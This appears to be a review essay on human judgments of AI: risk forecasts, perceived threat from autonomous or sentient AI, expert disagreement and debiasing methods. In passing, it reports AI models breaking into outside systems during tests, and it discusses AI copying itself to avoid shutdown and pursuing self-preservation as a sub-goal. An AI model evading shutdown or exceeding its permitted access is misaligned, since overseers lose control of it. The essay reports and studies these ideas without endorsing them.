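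Slightly different numbers would reverse the result. If the chance of disaster had risen to 0.25, the overall risk would have gone up to 10%. At 0.2, it would have stayed at 8%, and researchers who asked only for the total would have found no effect, even though the threat had changed both beliefs. Researchers therefore need to ask about capability and danger separately.

A single percentage can also hide how little the forecaster knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with stars on at least one side and at most four. The chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from 1 in 6 to 4 in 6. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 8% may be just as unsure.

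### Fear of an AI that acts on its own

Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, tested which capacities make AI seem threatening. In four preregistered experiments, 2,702 Americans read about Corion, a fictional AI assistant. The autonomous Corion could turn itself on, and when a breeze cooled the room, it stopped its calculations to read about wind. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze. In other versions, Corion lacked these capacities. Everyone then rated how harmful AI in general is, with statements such as "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people".

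| Experiment | People | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm | Effect of sentience on perceived harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Up 0.28 standard deviations | Not varied |
| 2 | 256 | Not varied | Up 0.32 |
| 3 | 741 | Up about 0.24 | No reliable change |
| 4 | 1,451 | Up about 0.11 | No reliable change |

Autonomy raised perceived harm in every experiment that varied it, though the effect in the largest experiment was barely significant (p = 0.043). Sentience raised perceived harm only in the second experiment. The text in that experiment didn't mention autonomy, but people who read about Corion's feelings also rated it about 37 points higher on autonomy, on a scale from 0 to 100. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that this assumed autonomy may have worried them. Sentience didn't raise perceived harm in the later experiments, which specified both capacities.

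Gray and Wegner found nearly the reverse for unease, as a computer that could feel seemed much creepier than one that could plan. The results for harm fit ordinary caution better than distinctiveness threat, because an assistant that switches itself on and picks its own goals is harder to control, regardless of what people think about human uniqueness. People mostly see feelings as what separates them from machines, so if blurring that boundary made AI seem harmful, the sentient Corion should have been more alarming than the autonomous one.

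Pauketat and colleagues raise a doubt by noting that chickens feel pain too, whereas people tend to regard autonomy as uniquely human. An autonomous machine might therefore threaten human distinctiveness more than one that feels pain. The researchers didn't measure distinctiveness threat, and their harm scale mixes threats to identity with threats to jobs and safety, so the experiments can't settle the question.

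Describing Corion as autonomous never detectably changed support for banning advanced AI. Describing it as sentient raised support in the second experiment, lowered it in the third and made no difference in the fourth. People who thought AI more harmful supported bans more, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58, but the descriptions may have changed perceived harm too little to produce a detectable change in support. In the first experiment, a rise of 0.28 standard deviations in perceived harm would predict a rise of about 0.14 in support for bans. The researchers observed a rise of 0.12, which is too small to detect with 254 people.

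The story about an imaginary assistant changed readers' beliefs about AI in general. This may be a sign of bias, since the story is not evidence about real AI, but readers may also have taken it as a hint about which kind of AI the questions meant.

### Whether mistakes are reassuring

If people feel threatened by AI because it rivals human abilities, seeing it make mistakes should reassure them. Gabbiadini, Manfredi and colleagues (2026), in *When the Source Is Artificial*, tested this with 138 people, nearly all Italian, who watched a nine-second video of a basketball going into a hoop. Some believed OpenAI's video generator Sora had made it, and others believed a professional had. Participants saw either a flawless version, which was the same under both labels, or a flawed one. In the flawed AI video, the ball passed through the rim in a physically impossible way, while the flawed human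 video was shaky and pixelated.

Identity threat averaged 4.20 out of 7 among people who believed AI had made the video and 3.53 among the others. Errors did not reliably affect identity threat or anything else the researchers measured. The label did not reliably affect realistic threat, which covers jobs and safety (p = 0.26).

The label appeared to make people feel that AI threatens human identity without making them think it more dangerous. This is only weak evidence against the idea that identity threat readily turns into fear of harm, because scores for the two threats correlated at 0.80 and 138 people are too few to show that the label affects one and not the other. Participants had also just described how they felt about knowing who made the video, which drew their attention to the label. Malecki and colleagues found no rise in identity threat in their larger experiment with AI pictures.

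The result for errors is weak too. Each version had only about 35 viewers, and the researchers didn't check whether viewers noticed the impossible shot or thought it was as bad as a shaky camera. The threat questions were about AI in general, and one flawed basketball video is little evidence of what AI can do. A better test would show people AI failing at something they had thought it could do well.

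### An eight-week argument between forecasters

Ratings on a seven-point scale don't show how likely people think a catastrophe is, but forecasters and AI experts have given probabilities. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, then spent two months in 2023 trying to find out why such people disagree.

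In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe this follow-up as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them. Because the institute chose people who disagreed, the useful result is how little the gap between the groups closed, rather than its initial size.

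Participants spent 25 to 100 hours on the project, with a median of 80 for the sceptics and 31 for the concerned group. They debated on a forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views. They also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates. Most of these would resolve by 2030.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
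|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

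An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates of its likelihood and none raised them. But three of the six attributed the change to the political response to AI, which had grown after the release of GPT-4, rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

The institute considered four explanations for the lasting disagreement. It found moderate evidence that a lack of engagement or understanding was not the cause, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations for the years to 2030 explained little of the disagreement. One of the most useful questions for narrowing it was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would reduce the gap between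 a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

Expectations about the longer term explained more of the disagreement. The groups differed on how soon AI will far surpass humans, how often it will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society will respond. The sceptics also assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The concerned group gave more weight to long theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated.

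Both groups thought powerful AI about 90% likely by 2100, so nearly all of their disagreement was about what would happen if someone builds it. Dividing each group's final estimate of disaster by its estimate for powerful AI gives the chance of disaster if powerful AI is built, which is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. These figures are rough because they combine medians from separate questions. But the sceptics expected powerful AI as firmly as the concerned group did, so their low estimates can't be explained by a belief that machines will never match humans.

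Denial could still affect beliefs about what happens after AI outperforms people at most mental work. The sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force in the world was 2450, some 350 years after they expected it to reach that point. Someone attached to human superiority might find that delay comforting. But some sceptics gave practical reasons for doubting that mental ability is enough for AI to replace humans in this way, such as the importance of physical abilities and the many tasks that may still need people. The institute didn't measure whether either group felt threatened.

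Adversarial collaborations often fail to produce agreement on other subjects too. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported changing their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. Results so far haven't shown which side to trust on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. It isn't yet known whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on existential risk. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* defers that question until after 2030.

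### Seeing AI as a tool or as an agent

Opinions about capability differ more in a broader sample. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people who work on or study machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

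| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Field found two clusters of beliefs. Respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that others overstate the risks, while those who expected AI to develop its own drives were more concerned. This pattern might appear if researchers protected their sense of human distinctiveness by denying machines any real agency, but it might also appear if they were generalising from the software they use every day. Field didn't ask how respondents felt about human uniqueness.

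Field's own explanation is that many experts don't know the research on AI safety. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Another term, "scalable oversight", refers to supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors. Among people familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

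Those figures don't show that ignorance causes scepticism, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was also weak, at -0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Much of that correlation may come from the safety researchers, who numbered only about ten and mostly came from a fellowship programme that also funded the survey.

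Field also asked people to read one of four short texts and then rate the statements again. Three were about the dangers of technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. None clearly changed people's views. Those views may have been firmly held, but a short excerpt can't replace years of reading, and only 87 people got this far in the survey.

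### What researchers and the public worry about

In Field's survey, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, so even many of the sceptics took it seriously. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024. But only about 3% of them named existential risk as their single biggest worry about AI, while around 10% named each of malicious use, misuse and misinformation.

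The two results are compatible because a person can take a risk seriously without considering it the most important one. Field cites an earlier survey in which about 40% of AI researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. Similarly, Pauketat and colleagues cite a survey in which 48% of American adults in 2023 agreed that AI was a likely cause of human extinction, but this doesn't show that extinction was their main worry.

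Few of the researchers named a worry that resembles identity threat. About 1% mentioned the loss of human creativity, another 1% the loss of human agency or meaning, and 0.7% the difficulty of telling AI from humans. These worries may influence people who don't name them first, or who don't recognise them in themselves. Still, if identity threat drives researchers' fears of AI, the fact that they hardly mention it needs explaining.

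Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or the control of AI as their main worry (5% versus 1%), and less likely to name hype (2% versus 10%). This fits the prediction that people who deny AI's potential will worry less about catastrophe. It would also fit a simpler explanation, that people who think AGI can't be built have no reason to fear it. Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so believing in AI's power doesn't necessarily make people want to hold it back.

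O'Donovan and colleagues compared the researchers with members of the British public surveyed in 2023. Both groups chose the same three harms most often from a list: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But 36% of the public thought AI couldn't have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with less than 1% of researchers. The public's greater pessimism therefore seems to have more to do with expecting few benefits than with fearing different harms, though the researchers came from 92 countries and the public sample only from Britain.

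### Motives on both sides

Professional interests, as well as identity, could distort people's estimates. Safety researchers' jobs and reputations depend partly on AI being dangerous, while people who build AI have reason to hope that it isn't. In Field's survey, people in industry agreed most strongly that the risks are overstated. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to think the public worries too much.

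Such explanations are too easy to invent, because anyone can use them against whichever side they disagree with. Someone who thinks the risk is high can blame the sceptics' salaries, and someone who thinks it is low can blame the safety researchers' grants. With a small change, people can use the same argument against those who worry about nuclear war. They can even use it to attribute the opposite bias to the companies, which might benefit from talk of danger because it makes their products sound powerful.

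The evidence only partly fits these explanations. Researchers in companies were more likely than others to name hype (7% against 4%) and job losses (9% against 7%) as their main worry, although neither makes their employers look good. In the adversarial collaboration, every concerned participant who changed their estimate lowered it, though a career interest in AI seeming dangerous would encourage the opposite. But the published report hid their names, so they risked little by lowering an estimate.

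Selection could lead safety researchers to give higher risk estimates than forecasters even if nobody's job had biased their beliefs. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% is unlikely to devote a career to reducing it, while a forecaster who puts it at 20% may leave forecasting to do so. To distinguish selection from motivated reasoning, researchers would have to record people's estimates before they chose their jobs and again some years later.

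Group loyalty is also hard to identify. For both sides in the adversarial collaboration, a highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds. This could reflect a wish to agree with friends, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would take it as a sign of new evidence if a trusted colleague changed their mind. They mention motivated reasoning as a possible reason for the lack of agreement but didn't test for it.

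The sceptics were also less dismissive than their estimates suggest. One wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. People who disagree greatly about the probability of a catastrophe can therefore still agree that governments should act.

### Intrusions into real systems

The sceptics wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. In 2026, AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real outside systems during tests. These intrusions are relevant to whether capable AI will stay within the limits people set for it, though they are far from causing human extinction and differ from an AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A person who becomes more worried after reading about them has a good reason unrelated to human uniqueness, and these models had no humanlike face or body to blur the boundary between humans and machines.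 Distinctiveness threat could still make some readers react more strongly than others to the same report, but that alone wouldn't show which readers were closer to the truth.

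## Which debiasing methods have been tested

Debiasing means making judgments more accurate, but researchers who have tried to change people's reactions to AI have mostly had other aims. Some wanted people to like machines more or feel less threatened by them, and others studied how much of a mind people attribute to machines. Changes in these reactions don't show that people's judgments have become more accurate.

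To show that a method reduces bias, researchers need to know the right answer, or at least show that something irrelevant no longer affects people's judgments. Suppose a program passes 70% of the tests in some field, but Anna guesses 50% and Ben guesses 80%. An exercise that makes them like AI more may leave both guesses unchanged. An exercise that adds 20 points to every guess would make Anna right but leave Ben 30 points too high.

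The table grades each method by what researchers have tested it on. A top grade doesn't mean that the method worked.

| Method | Grade | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|
| Believing that human minds can grow | Tested on judgments about AI | Threat, comfort with robots, how humanlike AI seems |
| Self-affirmation | Tested on judgments about AI | Fear of losing a job to robots |
| Contact with robots | Tested on judgments about AI | Attitudes to robots |
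| Messages about what a language model is | Tested on judgments about AI | Mental capacities attributed to models, reliance on their answers |
| Hiding the source | Tested on judgments about AI | Ratings of texts and pictures, and choices between them |
| Fixing criteria before the result | Tested only on other subjects | Hiring decisions |
| Considering the opposite | Tested only on other subjects | Views on the death penalty, impressions of personality |
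| Lists of consciousness indicators | Only proposed as a remedy for bias | Nothing yet |

Matched testing, scored forecasts and adversarial collaboration would also get the top grade.

### Believing that human minds can grow

People who believe human abilities can improve, which psychologists call a growth mindset, may have less reason to see a machine's progress as a permanent loss of standing than people who think abilities are fixed. Dang and Liu (2022), in *A growth mindset about human minds promotes positive responses to intelligent technology*, concluded that holding this belief about human minds makes people respond more positively to intelligent machines. A more positive response to a machine doesn't imply a more accurate judgment of what it can do.

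*Human-robot swarm interaction* (2024) describes a later virtual reality experiment in which researchers led some people to think that the human mind can grow and others to think that it is fixed, then had them interact with a group of robots. When the robots seemed to form a close-knit unit, people with the growth mindset told them more about themselves and showed less anxiety. They also felt closer to the robots, which statistically accounted for both effects. But telling a robot more about themselves doesn't show that people judged it well, and it may be unwise if a company keeps the recording.

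*Better than Us* is more relevant to distinctiveness threat because it measured identity threat. People who think their abilities can change reported less identity threat from robots than people who think their abilities are fixed, and were more likely to play against a robot after imagining they had lost to it. People who think their abilities are fixed found autonomous robots more threatening to jobs and safety as well as to human identity. Since the belief is linked to both kinds of threat, changing it wouldn't show which kind had been affecting people's judgments.

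*Mindsets and mirrors* reports that people with a growth mindset felt less threatened by AI and saw it as more humanlike. This gives some support to the idea that feeling threatened makes people deny machines human qualities, but it doesn't show that the less threatened people were right. The difference between mindsets was larger for AI with fewer humanlike features, which is where seeing AI as humanlike is most likely to be a mistake.

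Making people feel less threatened by AI could also make them less accurate by hiding a real risk. *Mechanisms underlying university students' perceived AI threat* offers some reassurance. Students with a growth mindset felt more in control and thought their effort more worthwhile, and students who felt this way tended to feel less threatened by AI. The mindset itself had no direct link to perceived threat. The researchers infer that it helps students cope without leading them to deny the risks to their skills and careers, but they didn't compare the students' fears with what happened to those careers.

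More recent work is still about acceptance. Wieland, Keating and Mohnen (2026), in *From understanding resistance to fostering acceptance*, investigate whether a growth mindset can help organisations introduce generative AI. Some researchers argue that growth mindset programmes in schools have small effects that replicate poorly, so the experiments with robots need repeating too.

### Self-affirmation and contact

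In a self-affirmation exercise, people write about something they value, on the theory that feeling secure makes them react less defensively to a threat. Science Focus' *Fears that robots are taking our jobs are overstated* describes an online experiment in which Kai Chi Yam's team asked 400 volunteers to write down values that mattered to them, such as friendship, a sense of humour or athletic skill. The exercise reduced their fear that robots would replace them at work.

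People learn nothing about whether a robot will take their job by writing about friendship. If the exercise changes their estimate of the risk, something irrelevant has influenced either the original estimate or the new one. A lower estimate is better only if people were too worried to begin with, and it would be worse for someone whose employer has already ordered the robots.

The exercise may also work by encouraging social creativity. Humour was on Santoro and Monin's list of distinctively human traits, and friendship is close to several others. Writing about these things may make people feel better because it reminds them of what machines seem to lack. They would then feel less threatened because they believed more strongly that humans are different, which might not make their judgments about machines more impartial. Having people write only about values unrelated to the difference between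 humans and machines would help test this.

Nunes (2026), in *Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, also studies self-affirmation, with acceptance as the outcome.

Contact could correct false beliefs more directly, by letting people see what machines are like. In the pilot study *Attitudinal Change in Elderly Citizens Toward Social Robots*, older people met a social robot one to one several times. Their stated attitudes to robots did not change significantly, and information about what the robot could do made no significant difference either. A pilot can easily miss a modest change. Attitudes are also the wrong measure of whether contact corrects false beliefs, because someone could learn exactly what a robot can do and like it no better.

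People can feel threatened by a capable machine and still want to use it. In *Head and Heart*, Grundke (2023) had 104 people interact with the robot NAO in a laboratory and 589 interact with a simulated AI online. Participants felt that their status was threatened when the machine did job-related tasks better than they could. Yet those who felt more threatened were more willing to interact with it. The machine's usefulness explained much of this link, because it predicted both threat and willingness. Willingness to interact with a machine is therefore a poor guide to whether a debiasing method has reduced threat, let alone bias.

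Grundke earlier used videos of a human harming a robot to test whether empathy reduces aversion to robots that seem to have minds. The test was inconclusive because the robot's mental abilities hadn't caused any aversion.

Many people now have more contact with AI than a laboratory study could provide. For *Exploring Associations Among AI Usage, Anthropomorphism, and Perceived Human Uniqueness in Adolescents*, Pan, Xu and Ward surveyed 487 people aged 13 to 19 in late 2024. Participants rated how well humans and AI can plan and act on purpose, and how much each can feel, on scales from 0 to 10. The researchers measured perceived human uniqueness by subtracting the AI's score from the human score. On average, humans scored 3.8 points higher than AI for planning and 6.0 points higher for feeling.

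Adolescents who used AI more saw a smaller difference. Each extra point on a five-point scale of AI use was associated with a gap 0.61 points narrower for planning and 0.79 points narrower for feeling, mainly because heavier users gave AI higher scores. This is a correlation, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that using AI may change what adolescents believe about it, or that those who already think it can plan and feel may use it more.

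The way people fill in questionnaires could also contribute. Someone who tends to choose high numbers could report more AI use and give AI a higher score for feeling, but couldn't raise the human score if it was already at the maximum, as it was for at least half of the adolescents. The scale of AI use is also broad enough to include unlocking a phone with a face or fingerprint, which teaches people little about whether AI can plan or feel.

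Even if using AI narrows the gap, it may not make people's judgments more accurate. Heavier users gave AI higher scores for feeling as well as planning, and nobody knows the right score for feeling.

### Describing a model as a machine, a tool or a companion

Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, tested whether a short message can change beliefs about AI minds. In November 2024, they randomly assigned 470 Americans with little knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos or none. The videos were under five minutes long and had the same narrator and similar graphics. One presented language models as machines that "simply predict what word comes next". Another presented them as tools and gave tips on using them. The third presented them as companions and compared talking to one to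 "talking to a close friend who truly cares about you". Both quotations are from an earlier report on the experiment, Chen, Kim and colleagues' *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*.

Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how capable language models are of 40 things. People who had watched the companion video gave higher ratings than the others for cognitive capacities such as reasoning (5.00 against 4.47) and for emotional capacities (2.15 against 1.62), but not for physical ones such as getting hungry. The overall effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned. The machine video did not reliably lower ratings compared with no video, so reminding people that a model predicts words may do little to reduce over-attribution where it exists.

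People who had watched any video were more confident in their answers than those who hadn't (4.95 against 4.47), but the videos can't all have made people more accurate, because they led to different answers about the same systems. Added confidence is a drawback in a debiasing method unless the new belief is more accurate than the old one.

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 people and got the same effect from the companion video. They also asked everyone eight difficult factual questions, each with an answer from a fictitious language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers included a contradiction, such as that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal but that the authorities have banned diving there.

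The videos made no reliable difference to how often people agreed with Theta overall. But people who had watched the machine video agreed with Theta's contradictory answers 57% of the time, compared with 62% for all participants. Although a contradiction is usually a good reason for doubt, distrusting contradictory answers couldn't make people more accurate in this experiment, because the researchers had made half of the contradictory answers right and half of the consistent answers wrong.

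The experiment also shows how contact can mislead people. Participants who had watched the companion or tool video gave language models lower cognitive ratings if they worked through Theta's answers first. They may have been learning from experience, but the researchers had deliberately made Theta unreliable. Contact makes people's judgments more accurate only if the machine they encounter is typical of those they later judge.

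Average ratings of cognitive capacities also fell between the two experiments, from 5.58 to 5.22 on the items common to both, although language models improved over those nine months. People may have begun to underrate the models. But the researchers selected the first sample partly by knowledge of AI and the second by how often people used it, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

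Researchers could test whether the videos reduce bias in judgments of a particular AI model's reasoning and memory, though not its feelings. They could show people the videos, ask them to predict the model's scores on tests of those abilities, and compare the predictions with the results. The same design would work for growth mindsets, self-affirmation and contact.

### Hiding the source

Changing the procedure can reduce a bias without changing how anyone feels. Judges who don't know that a program wrote a story can't mark it down for that reason. Hiding the label is the best-supported way to stop it from affecting judgments of a finished work, based on Haverals and Martin's comparison of labelled and unlabelled passages. Raj and colleagues tried other remedies that kept the label, and these mostly failed.

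Judges may still guess who wrote each story when the source is hidden. If believing a program wrote a story lowers its rating by 0.4 points, and judges guess correctly 70% of the time, they will mark down 70% of the AI stories and 30% of the human ones. The average penalty for AI stories relative to human ones then shrinks from 0.4 points to 0.16. Asking judges afterwards who they think wrote each story would show how well the source was hidden.

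Hiding the source also removes information that judges sometimes need. An exam marker should know whether the candidate could have memorised the answers, which is a particular concern with language models. The problem is worse for judgments about consciousness. "I'm in pain" is much better evidence of pain from a person than from a language model, so a judge who doesn't know the source can't tell how much weight to give it.

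Nor does hiding the source repair a marking scheme that rewards only human methods.

### Fixing the criteria before the result

People can shift their criteria without noticing. In *Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005), participants assessed applicants for jobs such as police chief and tended to decide that the job required whatever qualifications the male applicant had. The discrimination disappeared when they committed to the criteria before learning the applicants' gender. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent experiment on judgments about AI, where people would commit to a standard before learning whether a machine or a person had met it.

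In a hypothetical case, a law firm wants to know whether an AI system can find risky clauses in contracts. A panel writes 200 questions and sets a pass mark of 80%, the same mark it uses for trainee lawyers. The system gets 168 right, a score of 84%. Some panel members now want to raise the pass mark to 90%.

| Reason for the change | Is it legitimate? | How to apply it to people |
|---|---|---|
| The test must be too easy if a machine can pass | No | Ask whether a trainee's 84% would have led to the same proposal |
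| The system had seen some of the questions before | Yes, but it calls for a new score, not a new mark | Leave the same questions out of the trainees' scores |
| Luck could explain the result | Yes, as a reason for a longer test | Give trainees the longer test too |
| The system can find the answers without reading the contracts | Yes, because the test doesn't measure what the panel thought | Give trainees the questions without the contracts |
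| The firm now wants to use the system without supervision | Yes, for that decision | Set the same mark for trainees who want to work unsupervised |

Suppose the panel discovers that 50 of the questions were on a public website, and that the system got all 50 right. Without them, its score is 118 out of 150, or 79%, which is below the original pass mark. The members who doubted the system were right, and they could show it without changing the standard.

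Luck is also a reasonable concern. With 200 questions, a score of 84% is compatible with a true ability of about 79% to 89%. But a trainee with the same score would have the same margin of error, so if the panel passes the trainee and asks the system to sit a longer test, it needs some other reason to treat them differently.

Using an AI system without supervision may justify holding it to a stricter standard. A trainee who misreads a clause affects a few contracts, while a system could repeat the same mistake in thousands. But this doesn't show that the system is worse at finding risky clauses, and the same reasoning applies to people whose mistakes would be repeated, such as a lawyer who drafts a template for the whole firm.

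The panel can test the proposed 90% mark on the firm's own qualified lawyers. If only a third of them reach it, the panel must conclude either that the other two-thirds can't find risky clauses or that the mark is too high. Whatever it decides, it should record whether the system passed or failed under the original rule, explain any new rule, and use the new rule from the next round onwards. The same applies if the system scores 76% and its supporters want to lower the mark.

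Fixing the criteria early also has weaknesses. A panel can commit to a bad test and then feel obliged to accept the result. Vague criteria give little protection, because members who have agreed that a system must "show understanding" can decide what that means after they see the score. And a panel that already knows roughly how current systems perform can set the pass mark just above that level.

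### Considering the opposite

People tend to find more fault with a study when they dislike its conclusion. In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested a remedy that people can use after they have seen the evidence. They gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty studies on whether it deters murder. Asking participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible did little to help. Telling them to ask themselves whether they would have judged the same study the same way if it had found the opposite worked much better. A second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, also favoured this instruction.

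A researcher who has watched a language model fail a puzzle could ask whether they would have taken success as evidence that it can reason. If not, they shouldn't take the failure as evidence that it can't.

Under probability theory, if failing a test would lower a researcher's estimate that a model can reason, passing it must raise the estimate, though not necessarily by as much. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can reason. The researcher expects a model that can reason to pass an easy test 99% of the time, and one that can't to pass it 80% of the time by using shortcuts. A pass should then raise the estimate to about 55%, while a failure should lower it to about 5%. A researcher who counts every failure but ignores every pass is therefore making a mistake.

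The method depends on people imagining the opposite result honestly. Someone determined to dismiss a machine can insist that a success would have impressed them. Others may overcorrect and abandon a sound judgment. The writing tasks that Baker and colleagues set don't test this method, because people argued about God or baseball, not the robot.

### Lists of consciousness indicators

A panel can't fix a pass mark for consciousness in the same way, because nobody can check whether systems that reach the mark are conscious. Researchers can still agree in advance on what counts as evidence. In 2023, Butlin, Long and colleagues published a list of 14 indicators drawn from several scientific theories of consciousness, and in 2025 they published an updated account, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious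 when it is available to many parts of the mind at once, so an assessor would look for a mechanism in the AI that shares information this way.

The list directs attention to how a machine works rather than to its face or fluent conversation. It also makes it harder for an assessor to invent a new requirement whenever a machine meets an old one.

But the choice of theories can reintroduce bias. Butlin and colleagues assume, as a working hypothesis, that the right computations are enough for consciousness, so their list can't persuade anyone who thinks only living things can be conscious. The theories come mostly from research on humans, so they may miss forms of consciousness unlike ours. And once a list is public, developers can build systems to satisfy it.

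Chella (2026), in *Sentient AI in robots and agents*, proposes rules for using indicators of consciousness, to prevent people from both over-attributing it and dismissing it prematurely. Assessors would rate each indicator separately instead of giving the system one overall score. At level 1, a system only produces words or behaviour that imitation or role-play could explain. At level 4, experiments that alter a mechanism inside the system show that the mechanism is responsible for the relevant ability. Level 5 requires strong evidence of several kinds, replicated by independent teams. It would call for exceptional precautions but still wouldn't prove that the system is conscious.

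Chella gives the example of a robot that cares for an elderly person and says, "I am worried about you." The sentence alone is weak evidence of feeling. Assessors would learn more by checking whether the robot uses the same internal record of the person's risk to plan, update its memory and explain its actions, and whether removing its memory disrupts particular abilities. They would record the reactions of people who meet the robot separately, so that they don't mistake a user's affection or unease for evidence about the robot.

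Several of the rules would make it harder for an assessor's preferences to decide the outcome. Before collecting evidence, researchers would publish how they will turn it into ratings. At least two people would rate the evidence independently, and a third would rate it if their disagreement could change a decision. They would report disagreements and conflicts of interest. Assessors would also have to distinguish "not assessed" from "no evidence found". This matters for commercial models because a company's refusal to let researchers inspect a system doesn't show that the system lacks what they were looking for.

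The rules still leave room for judgment. A system reaches level 3 only if several different functions draw on the same internal state. Chella suggests normally requiring three functions, chosen and justified in advance, and calls that number a convention. An assessor who sees a system with three and then asks for a fourth is doing the same thing as the panel members who wanted to raise the pass mark.

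Nobody seems to have tested whether these rules, or any list of indicators, make assessors less biased. Researchers could do so without knowing which machines are conscious. They could give two groups of assessors the same technical description of a robot, but show one group a photograph of it with a lifelike face and the other a photograph of it with a bare metal face. If the ratings differed, the robot's appearance would still be influencing the assessors.
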